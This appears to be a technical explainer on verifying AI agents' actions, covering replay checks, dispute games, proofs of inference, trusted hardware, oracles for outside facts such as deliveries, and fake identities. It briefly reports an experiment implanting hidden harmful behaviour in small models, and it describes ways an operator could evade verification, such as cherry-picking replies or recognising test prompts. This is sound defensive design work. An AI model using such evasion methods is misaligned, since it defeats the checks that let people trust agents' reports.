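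A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. The operator can make this repeatable by recording the seed of the random number generator, or by setting the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the token with the highest score.

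The scores themselves can still change, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3)=0.6.$$

A model computes each score by adding thousands of products. Providers process requests from many customers in one batch, and the graphics processor (GPU) may divide up the sums differently when the batch size changes. As *CoRun* (2026) explains, the same prompt can therefore produce different text even with a fixed seed. The text Anna's agent produces can thus depend on how busy the server was. Some models also send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other customers' requests can affect which experts a token uses.

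Usually one token scores well above the others, so the rounding doesn't affect which is chosen. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size changed a token 0.36% to 0.59% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, depending on the set of test problems. But one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token in a 200-token answer had an independent 0.45% chance of changing, about 59% of answers would differ somewhere.

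Even with reproducible arithmetic, it may be impossible to repeat a run on a hosted model, because the provider can update the model under the same name or withdraw it. If the weights are secret, only the provider could ever have repeated the run exactly.

### Making a model repeat itself exactly

Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size with batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that give the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. If the model, software and type of processor are also the same, the checker can run the model once and test whether the outputs are identical.

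The published slowdowns vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. In *CoRun*'s tests, batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version. *CoRun* proposes padding batches to the same shape instead, because most ordinary kernels already give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

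*EigenAI* (2026), however, reports only about 1.8% more delay on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and identical outputs in every run even when other work competed for the processor. These are the developer's measurements of its own system. They don't necessarily contradict the other results, because EigenAI used kernels tuned for particular hardware, and *LLM-42* acknowledges that faster repeatable kernels may be feasible with extensive work on each model and processor. A designer may therefore get exact repetition with little added delay by settling on one type of GPU, but every checker will then need that type too.

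*Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache determine which tokens and stored results reach the kernels, so an error in either can change the output even if the kernels are correct. The operator should therefore commit to the version of the whole serving system, not only the kernels.

### Accepting answers that nearly match

A checker who cannot reproduce the exact arithmetic can look for differences too large to come from rounding. In *DiFR*, the checker feeds the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and compares each token with the one the model would have chosen using the same seed. An occasional mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the checker continues from the recorded text. According to Zhou, *DiFR* found that more than 98% of tokens were identical on regeneration. The method requires access to the weights, so it suits open models.

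Zhou's own method compares finished texts and needs only access to the model through its provider. The verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and computes the share of positions at which the two texts have the same character:

$$\text{CharMatch}(O,O')=\frac{|\{i:O_i=O'_i\}|}{\max(|O|,|O'|)}.$$

The agent passes if this exceeds a threshold. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature zero, on a hundred prompts from six kinds of task. Two answers from the same model matched at 0.538 on average, and answers from different models at 0.114. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable at 0.987, GPT-4.1 reached 0.617, and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169. (The description of the study has a gap: ten repetitions of each prompt would take 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.)

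The measure exaggerates some differences. If the second answer begins with an extra word, nearly all the later characters are out of position, even if the rest of the answer is the same. This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Zhou sets 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. Different models score 0.114 on average, so a typical substitute would pass the prose threshold, although Zhou claims that they score well below it.

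Zhou also calculates the best single threshold for all the data, 0.146. Even at that threshold, one comparison is weak evidence, because the share of honest answers that fail and the share of substituted answers that pass add up to about 43%. For example, if the check failed 20% of honest answers, it would pass about 23% of substituted ones.

Repeating the test helps detect altered models. Zhou implanted hidden harmful behaviour in three small open models and compared them with the originals. Ten prompts exposed 99.1% of the altered models on average. These alterations also changed ordinary answers a great deal, and Zhou concedes that a more careful attacker might leave fewer traces.

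There is a simple bound on what repeated passes show. Suppose a substitute would fail on a share $p$ of prompts. The chance that it passes $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. If it passes them all, the checker can conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

$$p \le 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

Fifty passes limit $p$ to about 9% at 99% confidence, and 200 passes limit it to 2.3%. The prompts must be a random sample of the agent's real work, and the operator must not be able to recognise the tests. It would be safer to draw the sample from the committed record, using a random number that nobody knew when the operator anchored the record. Because every prompt must pass, an honest operator whose agent wrongly fails 1% of comparisons has about a 40% chance of failing a fifty-prompt test.

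### One agent that nobody can replay

Suppose Anna's purchase involves three agents. The first collects offers, the second picks the best, and the third places the order. Zhou argues that if nobody can verify the second agent, verification also fails for every step after it. The operator might have replaced the second agent's model with one that favours a particular shop. A replay of the third agent would then show only that it correctly processed a bad recommendation.

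For this reason, Zhou wants each sender to sign what it passes on, so that the receiver cannot later claim it received a different input. Signatures don't solve the problem of the second agent, because they show who sent the recommendation but not how the sender produced it. A missing record breaks the chain in the same way.

Zhou presents this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. Zhou advises putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end. Where that is impossible, Zhou suggests a human check, trusted hardware or a second execution. A human can reject a bad recommendation but cannot establish which model wrote it. The break affects only claims about how the agents reached their result, so anyone can still check that the third agent spent less than $150.

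### Re-running only when somebody objects

Checking every action at least doubles the computation. The optimistic rollups that inspired Kroehl avoid this by letting a claim stand unless someone challenges it within a fixed period.

The operator publishes the result of a computation and puts down a deposit. Anyone may repeat the computation and dispute the result. The two sides then compare their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this comparison within the disputed half about twenty times narrows a million steps to one. A referee, usually a program on the ledger, carries out that step and takes the loser's deposit.

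This works well for ordinary programs, where every honest computer gets the same result at each step. *TAO* (2025) adapts it to neural networks, where honest GPUs get slightly different results. The two sides narrow their dispute to one operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication, and a coordinator checks whether the difference between their results exceeds the error allowed for that operation. If the theoretical limit on rounding error is too loose to settle it, a committee votes using error levels measured in earlier tests, and the outcome then depends on trusting the committee.

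One honest checker can expose a false claim if it can get the data and raise an objection in time. But somebody has to have a reason to check. Suppose a check costs 10 cents and catching a false result earns $50. Checking pays only if more than one result in 500 is false. The verifier's dilemma is that if operators become more honest than that, checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating safe again.

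A large deposit doesn't solve the problem by itself. If somebody checks 1% of results, an operator who can gain $10 by cheating must risk losing at least $990 for cheating to be unprofitable on average. That is a lot to lock up for thirty-cent transactions. It would be better to pay checkers for each check and test them with planted errors, like the $151 test purchase. They could publish their findings in a public list such as the Validation Registry in ERC-8004, an Ethereum proposal for identifying agents.

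The challenge period also has to suit the business. If it lasts a week, the shop must either hold Anna's headphones that long or ship them before the result is final.

### Proving that the model ran

With a succinct proof, the checker doesn't have to run the model. Engineers translate the model into a large set of equations, and the operator commits to the weights. For each run, the operator produces a short proof that the published output satisfies the equations for those weights and the run's input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights and the input can stay secret. The checker still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions, the translation and, for some proof systems, a one-off setup.

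The computing resources needed for proving have fallen quickly. Grigor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such proofs scaled only to small and medium models, about the size of GPT-2. *Sable* (2026) has since proved runs of a model with about 32 billion parameters (weights). The table adds measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

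| Proof system and model | Reported cost of proving | Source |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run; 2.4 seconds to verify | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small to Large | 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token, on a GPU | *Sable* |
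| FlashProve, a larger model that uses experts | 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, on a GPU | *Sable* |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. If Sable's rate holds, proving 1,000 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 15 to 24 seconds. That is 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM took for a 13-billion-parameter model, though part of the speedup comes from a faster GPU. Sable does not yet hide anything, whereas zkLLM hides the weights and FlashProve includes zero knowledge. The GPT-2 figures look poor partly because much of the proving time doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only about 1.8.

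*NanoZK* (2026) divides the work into layers and keeps each layer's proof below 4 kilobytes. Proving the attention step, where the model relates tokens to one another, takes longer as the model gets wider, and the tests included no model wider than the smallest GPT-2.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a lighter method, in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals those along one path through the network. Each proof takes milliseconds to produce and check but is about 3.4 megabytes in size, and the check can miss errors outside the chosen path.

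Twenty seconds of GPU time might be reasonable for a large order, but not for a thirty-cent payment. The operator must also serve customers the same version of the model that it uses in its proofs. Sable fixes every rounding step and zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions, so a proof does not cover the same model running on ordinary software with different arithmetic.

### Proving that an action obeys a rule

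Proving that an agent's action obeyed a rule takes much less computation than proving that the agent ran as claimed. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes turning a policy into a logical predicate, then polynomial equations, and finally a succinct proof that accompanies the action. The receiving system checks the proof before allowing the action.

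Gabbay gives each logical statement a number, which is zero if the statement is true and positive if it is false. Equality, "and" and "or" become

$$[\![t=t']\!]=(t-t')^2,\quad [\![\phi\wedge\psi]\!]=[\![\phi]\!]+[\![\psi]\!],\quad [\![\phi\vee\psi]\!]=[\![\phi]\!]\cdot[\![\psi]\!].$$

Since none of these numbers can be negative, a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if either part is.

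Take the policy "amount at most 200", with the amount $a$ in whole dollars. The predicate is $a \le 200$. Gabbay's notation has a ready-made test for comparisons, but a proof system needs equations. A standard solution is to show that $200-a$ is not negative by writing it with eight binary digits, $b_0$ to $b_7$. Each digit must be 0 or 1, which is an "or" statement and so becomes a product. The whole policy is then

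$$\Bigl(200-a-\sum_{i=0}^{7}2^i b_i\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i=0}^{7} b_i^2\,(b_i-1)^2=0.$$

For an amount of 149, the difference is 51, or 00110011 in binary, and these digits make every term zero. For 201, the difference is −1. No choice of eight binary digits adds up to −1, so the left side stays positive and the operator cannot produce a valid proof.

The equation wrongly accepts an amount of −40, because 240 fits into eight binary digits. The programmer has to add the same test for $a$ itself to show that it is not negative. A checker who verified only the proof would not notice that this test was missing, so the scheme should publish the translation for others to inspect.

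Gabbay's certificate identifies the policy, the version of the program that translated it, the proposed action, the public data, the verification key and the proof system's settings, and ends with the proof. The digits can stay private, and so can the amount if the public data include a commitment to it.

The paper gives no measurements of the computation required. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used 531 constraints and took about a third of a second to produce a proof. Zhou estimates that a full language model would need around ten billion constraints. For a spending limit, the operator can therefore prove that the payment complies without also proving the model's computation.

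### Letting the processor vouch for the run

In a trusted execution environment, the processor hashes the program when it starts and can then sign a statement that links this hash to the program's output. The checker compares the hash with the declared one and verifies the signature. The operator should publish the source code and build instructions, because otherwise nobody can tell which program a matching hash identifies.

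Grigor and colleagues estimate that this takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long as an ordinary run, and current hardware can handle large language models. The weights can stay secret and the output doesn't have to be repeatable. Researchers have defeated hardware attestation in published attacks, however, and the signatures are only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys. The hardware also vouches only for the program it ran, which may be just one part of the agent. (Proof-of-Guardrail, for instance, uses it to attest that a safety filter ran.)

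### A different method for each step

Most agents call models and tools that other companies host, so no single method can verify everything they do. In the VET framework of Grigor and colleagues, the agent has an identity document that lists each component and how to verify it. A checker verifies each step with the method listed for that component, then confirms that the output of one step matches the input of the next. The whole check is only as strong as its weakest method, because an attacker who can defeat that method can forge the step it covers.

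For hosted models, this check uses Web Proofs. A third party, the notary, joins the encrypted connection between the operator and the provider. Splitting the keys prevents the operator from forging replies and the notary from reading them. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, and the operator can later reveal parts of the conversation without exposing the operator's passwords or instructions.

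The extra time a Web Proof takes depends on the length of the conversation, not the size of the model. For GPT-4o, a first message took 3.3 seconds with a Web Proof and 2.2 without. By the 32nd message it took 7.3 seconds, because every request resends the earlier conversation.

The researchers built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to show how the methods combine. It fetches prices and market sentiment through a relay in a trusted execution environment. The relay is fast but can read everything that passes through it, which doesn't matter for public prices. VeriTrade uses Web Proofs for its requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain secrets. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay handled both the market data and the model requests.

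This is useful evidence against a dishonest operator, but it comes from attestation, not recomputation. The checker has to trust the notary not to collude with the operator. The proof shows which reply came from the provider's server, but only the provider knows which model wrote it. An operator can also ask the same question ten times and present the answer it likes best, or reuse an old proof, because VET does not yet guarantee that a proof is fresh.

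### Choosing a method

The costs below come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Suitable when | What the checker needs | Whom or what the checker still trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-execution | The program is small, or the model is open and repeatable | Program, weights, inputs, settings and matching hardware | Own computer and software | At least one extra run per checker |
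| Sampled re-execution | There are many similar actions and a few errors are tolerable | The same, or access to the same hosted model version | Fair sampling; the provider, if it hosts the model | One extra run per sampled action |
| Disputed re-execution | The parties can wait for a result to become final | The same, throughout the challenge period | At least one active checker, and the referee | Almost nothing extra without checks or disputes; deposits and paid checkers otherwise |
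| Proof of the model's run | The weights are secret and the decision is valuable | Proof, verification key and commitment to the weights | Cryptography, translation and any setup | Seconds to minutes of proving |
| Proof that an action obeys a rule | The rule is simple and it doesn't matter which model acted | Proof, verification key and published rule | Cryptography, translation and any setup; the source of the facts | About a third of a second in one small prototype |
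| Trusted execution environment | The operator runs the software itself and needs speed or secrecy | Signed statement and the program's published hash | Chip manufacturer and the security of the hardware | 1 to 1.3 times an ordinary run |
| Web Proof | Another company hosts the model or tool | Signed conversation and the notary's key | Notary and provider | 1.2 to 1.8 times for a first message, 2 to 8 times by the 32nd |

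## The oracle problem: facts that the record cannot vouch for

Suppose Anna changes her terms so that her agent pays for office supplies only after they arrive. The agent runs the declared software, and the operator has committed to a complete log. According to the log, a courier delivered a $35 box of pens on Tuesday and the agent paid on Wednesday. Anyone can confirm that the entry hasn't changed since the operator anchored it, but the entry alone cannot show whether the pens arrived.

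### A problem that blockchains met first

On a blockchain, many computers run the same program and must all get the same result. If a program settles a bet on a football match and each computer fetches the score from the web, the answers might differ, so the program can use only data that is already on the ledger. The party or mechanism that puts the score there is called the oracle. The oracle problem is that the program's result is only as reliable as the oracle's report. If the report is wrong, every computer will get the same wrong result, and the program will pay the wrong person.

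Prediction markets have the most experience with this problem. Their users buy shares that pay out if some event happens, so somebody must decide whether it happened. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to decide this. An automated data feed can report the price of a currency but cannot judge whether two governments have reached an agreement. A trusted operator can judge that, but has to review every market. A market can also pay outsiders to propose answers, which spreads the work but invites mistakes and manipulation. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes a language model as a layer between automation and human arbitration. A model can interpret the question, but it still needs a source of evidence.

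The problem also arises in Kroehl's Combined Evidence Protocol, which tests five conditions about the organisations that rely on a scheme, such as how many there are and how independent they are of one another. He argues that a signal based on such conditions is only as trustworthy as the party that measures them. A measurer who can misreport them can produce or withhold the signal at will, and so becomes the central authority that the scheme was meant to avoid.

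### The case that recomputation solves it

Kroehl proposes publishing the data behind the count, anchoring their hash and location on several ledgers, and defining the measurement as a deterministic function of those data. A relying party, a sceptic and a regulator can each run the function and get the same result. He concludes that the oracle problem dissolves because nobody has a privileged position as measurer.

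This argument is strong for facts that the ledger alone determines. Anyone can use the ledger to check whether 31 days have passed since an entry, or whether a hundred different keys have signed a charter. In the optimistic rollups that Kroehl takes as his model, the signed transactions likewise determine each account's balance, so a checker who has the transactions needs no outside report.

Publication also helps when the inputs come from outside, because a liar has to commit to one specific falsehood that anyone with contrary evidence can find. This is much riskier than announcing a result without its inputs, as when an official announces a vote total without showing the ballots.

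When a box of pens is delivered, the published data, even if signed, are only someone's report that it arrived. A deterministic function run on that report gives everyone the same answer, whether or not the report is true.

### Who computes, who reports and who selects

Measuring involves three jobs that different parties may do: computing the result, supplying the inputs, and deciding which inputs to include. Suppose the operator's certificate claims that the agent paid only for orders that arrived. Let $A$ be the set of all the agent's orders and $F$ the set of orders in the published file. Write $D(i)=1$ if order $i$ really arrived and $d(i)=1$ if the file lists it as delivered. By recomputing, a checker can establish

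$$\text{paid}(i) \Rightarrow d(i)=1 \quad \text{for every } i \in F.$$

Another customer who is thinking of hiring the same operator wants to know something else:

$$\text{paid}(i) \Rightarrow D(i)=1 \quad \text{for every } i \in A.$$

The customer can infer this from the check only if the file contains every paid order and does not list any undelivered order as delivered. The table shows what happens when one party cheats at each job.

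| What goes wrong | Who cheats | What every checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| The file shows a paid order that never arrived, but the operator announces a pass | The operator, in computing the result | Fail, which exposes the operator |
| The pens never arrived, but the courier recorded them as delivered | The courier, in supplying an input | Pass |
| A paid order never arrived, and the operator left it out of the file | The operator, in selecting the inputs | Pass |

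Recomputation removes the need to trust whoever computes the result. The customer still depends on the courier's honesty and on the operator's selection.

Evidence can be selective even when no records are missing. A courier might hold both a delivery scan and a customer's complaint about the same parcel, and a rule based only on scans would still count the parcel as delivered. Everyone can at least read that rule in advance and object to it. The problem is worse if the operator can choose the evidence after the event, for example by checking three tracking services and submitting the result from whichever one shows "delivered".

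Kroehl's predicate has inputs of this kind. It counts an organisation only if it is active, has a high enough trust score and passes the registry's filter for fake identities. Kroehl writes that every input comes from the anchored data, so the result does not rest on the registry's judgement. That would be true if the data included everything a checker needs to rerun the filter and recalculate the score. If the data include only the filter's yes or no, checkers can only repeat the registry's judgement, not test it. Even with the full data, the score depends on endorsements and records that somebody had to supply, so Kroehl goes too far in claiming that the problem dissolves.

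### Signatures from both sides of a deal

The easiest remedy is to require a second signature, as MolTrust's interaction proofs do. Kroehl argues that if two different keys are required, a forger has to steal keys, which is much harder than inventing identities. This is right if the forger needs a stranger's signature, but one person can create both keys, and two real firms can sign a false entry that they both want. The shop wants to be paid and the operator wants a clean record, so both gain if the log shows the pens as delivered.

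A signature is much stronger evidence when the signer would lose by signing a false statement. Anna pays for the pens, so she has no reason to sign for a box that never came. But she could avoid paying for a box that did come by not signing, so the scheme needs a rule for when she doesn't respond. Counting a week of silence as delivery would let a dishonest shop bill customers who are on holiday for boxes it never sent, while counting it as non-delivery would let dishonest customers keep pens without paying.

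### Proof of what a website showed

A courier's tracking page is evidence that neither the shop nor the operator wrote. The operator can use a Web Proof, the kind of notarised connection that the VeriTrade trading agent uses, to show that the courier's website displayed "delivered". The checker then has to trust the notary and the website. If a driver dumps the parcel and marks it as delivered, the page and the proof look the same as for a real delivery.

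The operator can also choose when to take the proof. If the page shows "delivered" on Tuesday and "returned to sender" on Thursday, proofs from both days are genuine. The rule should therefore name the page, set the time for reading it (say, seven days after dispatch) and specify what happens if the page is unavailable.

The operator's software may also change the data after fetching them. According to a comment below Zwicker's article, a draft standard named WYRIWE ("what you read is what you execute") records the raw input, the rules for cleaning it and the cleaned version. A checker could then notice that the software had dropped a line such as "parcel damaged", though the raw input may still be false. Zwicker reports that in May 2026 an agent received a payment on a test network with "no oracle, no intermediary, no trusted third party", but he lists a gateway's attestation among the components,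 and anyone who relies on that attestation must trust the gateway.

### A named oracle

A scheme can name its oracle in advance and accept only inputs which that oracle has signed. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent that works this way on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, all derived from its private key. At each step it takes in five numbers, signed by the oracle, that describe its environment.

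A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid and belongs to that step. A program on the ledger then checks that the signing key is the one registered when the agent was created. It also checks that the step number is the expected one, so nobody can resubmit an old reading. In one continuous run, the agent completed 168 steps, paying a small charge from its account at each.

Nobody without the oracle's key can pass off other numbers as its readings, and if a reading proves false, everyone can see whose key signed it. But Suzuki lists trust in the oracle among the assumptions outside the proof. The proof is just as valid if the oracle signs five invented numbers.

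For Anna's deliveries, the courier could hold the registered key. The relying party should ask who chose that key and who can replace it, because an operator that chooses the oracle could register a second key of its own and use it to sign anything.

### Several reporters

The scheme could instead ask five reporters and accept the majority's answer, or the median if the answer is a number. Suppose each reporter is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are wrong is

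$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{5-k}\approx 0.0012,$$

or about one in 860. But if all five look up the parcel in the courier's database, one false scan misleads them all. If 5% of the scans are false, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as a single reporter would be. Adding a camera at Anna's door would help more than adding five more readers of the same database.

Honest reporters can also agree on a fact that somebody has manufactured. Liu and colleagues cite research by Dai and colleagues into the manipulation of prediction markets. These markets settle on prices from Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to programs on blockchains. The manipulators move the actual price shortly before settlement, so Chainlink can report it correctly and they still get the result they want. A rule for agents has the same weakness if it depends on a shop's rating or price at one particular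 minute.

### Deposits, disputes and votes

Staked reporting makes people put money behind their answers. The best-known example is UMA, which settles disputed markets for the prediction platform Polymarket. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750 on Polymarket. The answer becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged.

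After a challenge, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the question over two to four days. They submit hidden votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty. The design depends on the assumption that buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than a false result could earn.

That assumption can be written as an inequality. Let $S$ be the total value of the tokens available to vote and $G$ the gain from a false result. Winning takes 65% of the vote, so the design needs

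$$0.65\,S \ge G.$$

Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026, estimating $G$ as the value of the outstanding positions. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

The other markets were not necessarily safe, because a liar who wins the vote keeps his tokens. UMA treats the majority's answer as correct, so it penalizes the people who voted for the truth. A successful liar risks a fall in the token's price if the public loses confidence in UMA, but that fall may be unrelated to what he gained from the market.

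Control of the vote is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes and the largest thirteen held more than 65%, enough to pass a result. Some people may own several wallets, so even fewer people may control these votes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) adds that low participation also leaves the outcome to fewer people.

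### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. UMA's voters had confirmed "yes" after one person proposed it and another challenged it.

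Suspicion fell on one large token holder. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), from the news site CoinDesk, reported that a wallet named BornTooLate.Eth held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, ranked among the five largest stakers and had voted "yes". *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), from The Block, quoted an X user who accused one person of casting 5 million votes, or 25% of the total, from three accounts. That count is unverified. Even if it is right, 25% is far below the 65% threshold that Liu and colleagues give, so other voters must have supported "yes" too. Some may have done so because they expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty.

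The sums involved don't clearly indicate a planned theft. CoinDesk found that the market's largest winner made just over $55,000 and its largest loser lost about $73,000. It estimated that 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the wallet's owner had been collecting them for over a year. But the owner still had the tokens after the vote, so a $55,000 gain would have been worthwhile if the vote lowered their price by less than about 3%. None of these reports shows that the wallet's owner held a winning bet.

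Polymarket said the market had resolved too early and against the company's own clarification of the rules. It called the situation "unprecedented" and said it was working with UMA to prevent a repeat. But it refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". According to CoinDesk, UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended.

In June 2025, during a later dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, answered the general charge of collusion. He told DL News that he had seen no evidence of it, and that voters have a strong incentive to be honest because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. This is a reasonable argument against habitual lying but a weaker one against an occasional lie that lowers the token's value only slightly, and the minerals market shows that a false result can stand.

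Lambur was speaking about a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, he had appeared at a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. Both sides could see the photographs and disagreed only about what counts as a suit. The rule was vague, so more honest reporters would not have helped. "Delivered" can be vague in the same way if the courier leaves the parcel with a neighbour.

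### Someone above the vote

Liu and colleagues propose adding a more trusted reviewer above the voters. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal. The reviewer could take the deposits of those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the people who lost money. This gives voters a direct reason to be honest, provided the scheme holds their deposits long enough for an appeal. Liu and colleagues use 48 hours as a reference but leave the right period to future work.

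The scheme must also pay voters enough to look at the evidence. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, checking a market was assumed to cost each voter $1 on average. For 99% of the markets with enough stake behind them, about $120 or less in rewards was enough. The number of voters can be small because one or a few large holders often provide enough stake. The paper does not test the design with real voters and money.

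An appeal also brings back a party everyone has to trust, although that party only has to act in a few cases. Polymarket has already filled this role informally. The Block reports that in 2024 Polymarket overturned UMA's answer on whether Barron Trump was involved in a digital coin, whereas it let the answer stand in the minerals case. Polymarket's users were relying on the company's discretion as well as on the vote.

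None of this suits small purchases, because nobody would dispute a $35 box of pens if it meant posting a $750 bond and waiting up to four days for a vote. It would make more sense for the courier to put down one deposit covering a month of deliveries, and for an investigator to telephone a random sample of customers.

### Listing the inputs and who gains from a lie

A designer or relying party can go through a predicate's inputs as follows.

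1. Write down every value the predicate uses. Include approved lists, exchange rates, dates, and any score or yes-or-no answer that another program calculated.
2. Name the person or organisation that could have made each value false before the operator committed to it. "The blockchain" and "the tracking service's software" are not adequate answers. If the value is a score, either obtain the data behind it and list those too, or name whoever calculated it.
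3. Find out who decides whether the value goes into the file, and what the predicate does if it is missing.
4. Estimate what the source gains from a lie. If a thousand certificates rely on the same source, add up the gain across all of them, because one lie may affect them all.
5. Compare the gain with the expected loss, as when setting an operator's deposit. With gain $G$, loss $L$ when caught and chance $p$ of being caught, lying pays whenever $(1-p)\,G > p\,L$.
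6. Look for evidence from somebody with the opposite interest.

For Anna's deliveries, the list might look like this.

| Input | Source | What the source gains by lying | Evidence from somebody with another interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $35 | Payment provider | Very little | Anna's bank statement |
| The pens arrived | Courier | Saves a second trip or the cost of a lost parcel | Anna's signature or complaint |
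| The pens did not arrive | Anna | Free pens | The courier's photograph of the parcel at her door |
| These are all the orders | Operator | Keeps its certificate | The payment provider's list of payments |

Suppose a driver's false scan saves the courier $8 and customers' complaints expose one false scan in fifty. Lying is then unprofitable only if the courier loses more than $392 each time it is caught. If its contract makes it refund only the $35, the scheme needs a larger penalty or a better way to catch false scans.

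If no source for an input is good enough, the designer should narrow the claim. "Every paid order arrived" depends on what happened at Anna's door. The designer could replace it with "For every paid order, the courier's page showed 'delivered' seven days after dispatch", which needs only a complete list of orders and reliable proofs of the page. This claim is weaker, but the relying party can see that it depends on the courier and decide how far to trust that courier.

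## Deciding which agents and parties count: registries and fake identities

Suppose the operator of Anna's agent wants a stronger certificate, stating that at least fifty different merchants have traded with the agent and confirmed that it paid in full. The operator publishes fifty signed confirmations, and anyone can check the signatures and count the keys. But the operator could have written all fifty itself, because a program can create fifty keys in less than a second and a signature doesn't show whether two keys have the same owner.

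A rule that counts parties therefore needs a registry, which is a list of the agents, issuers or relying parties that the scheme recognises. Rules that don't count parties usually need one too. For example, to check Anna's spending limit, a merchant has to know which key belongs to her agent and which belongs to the bank that issued the agent's credential. Sybil identities, named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities, are identities that one party controls while pretending to be many parties.

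### Douceur's result

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) describes the problem of fake identities in a network whose members know one another only through messages. A member can test a newcomer directly or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for the newcomer.

A direct test has to demand something that one computer can't easily do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for ten seconds. If an attacker has $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest member, it can pass the test as

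$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

different members. Somebody with a server as fast as 200 laptops can pose as 200 merchants. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers can join whenever they like, one laptop can solve the puzzles one after another and create as many identities as its owner wants.

Vouching doesn't help much. If the network accepts anyone three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

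Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions. The members would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to coordinate so that all identities were tested at the same time. A market where firms of every size join at all hours doesn't meet these conditions. Some networks that seem to have no authority depend on a hidden one. For example, a network that allows one member per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses.

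The result rules out keeping every fake identity out. A scheme can still make fakes expensive or limit what they gain.

### Ways to decide who counts

| Method | How a party gets counted | How a cheat gets in | Whom or what the relying party trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official trusted list | An authority checks its documents | Forges documents, bribes an official or buys a listed firm | The authority |
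| Open registry | It pays a small fee | Pays the fee many times | Nobody, because a listing shows almost nothing |
| Registry with a public log | The registry's operator adds it, and everyone can see the entry | Deceives the operator without arousing suspicion | The operator, and whoever watches the log |
| Stake | It puts down a deposit | Puts down many deposits | Whoever can take the deposit away |
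| Proof of personhood | A person shows that they are not already listed | Pays other people for their credentials | The issuer and its test |
| Endorsement graph | Existing members vouch for it | Wins the trust of real members | The first members, and everyone who vouches |

An official list fits the merchant problem best when the parties are companies, since governments already register companies. EU governments, for example, publish signed lists of the firms whose electronic signature services meet the legal requirements. The drawbacks are delay, cost and dependence on one authority, which Kroehl wanted to avoid. One owner can also register several companies, so a scheme that requires independent merchants must include a check of who owns them.

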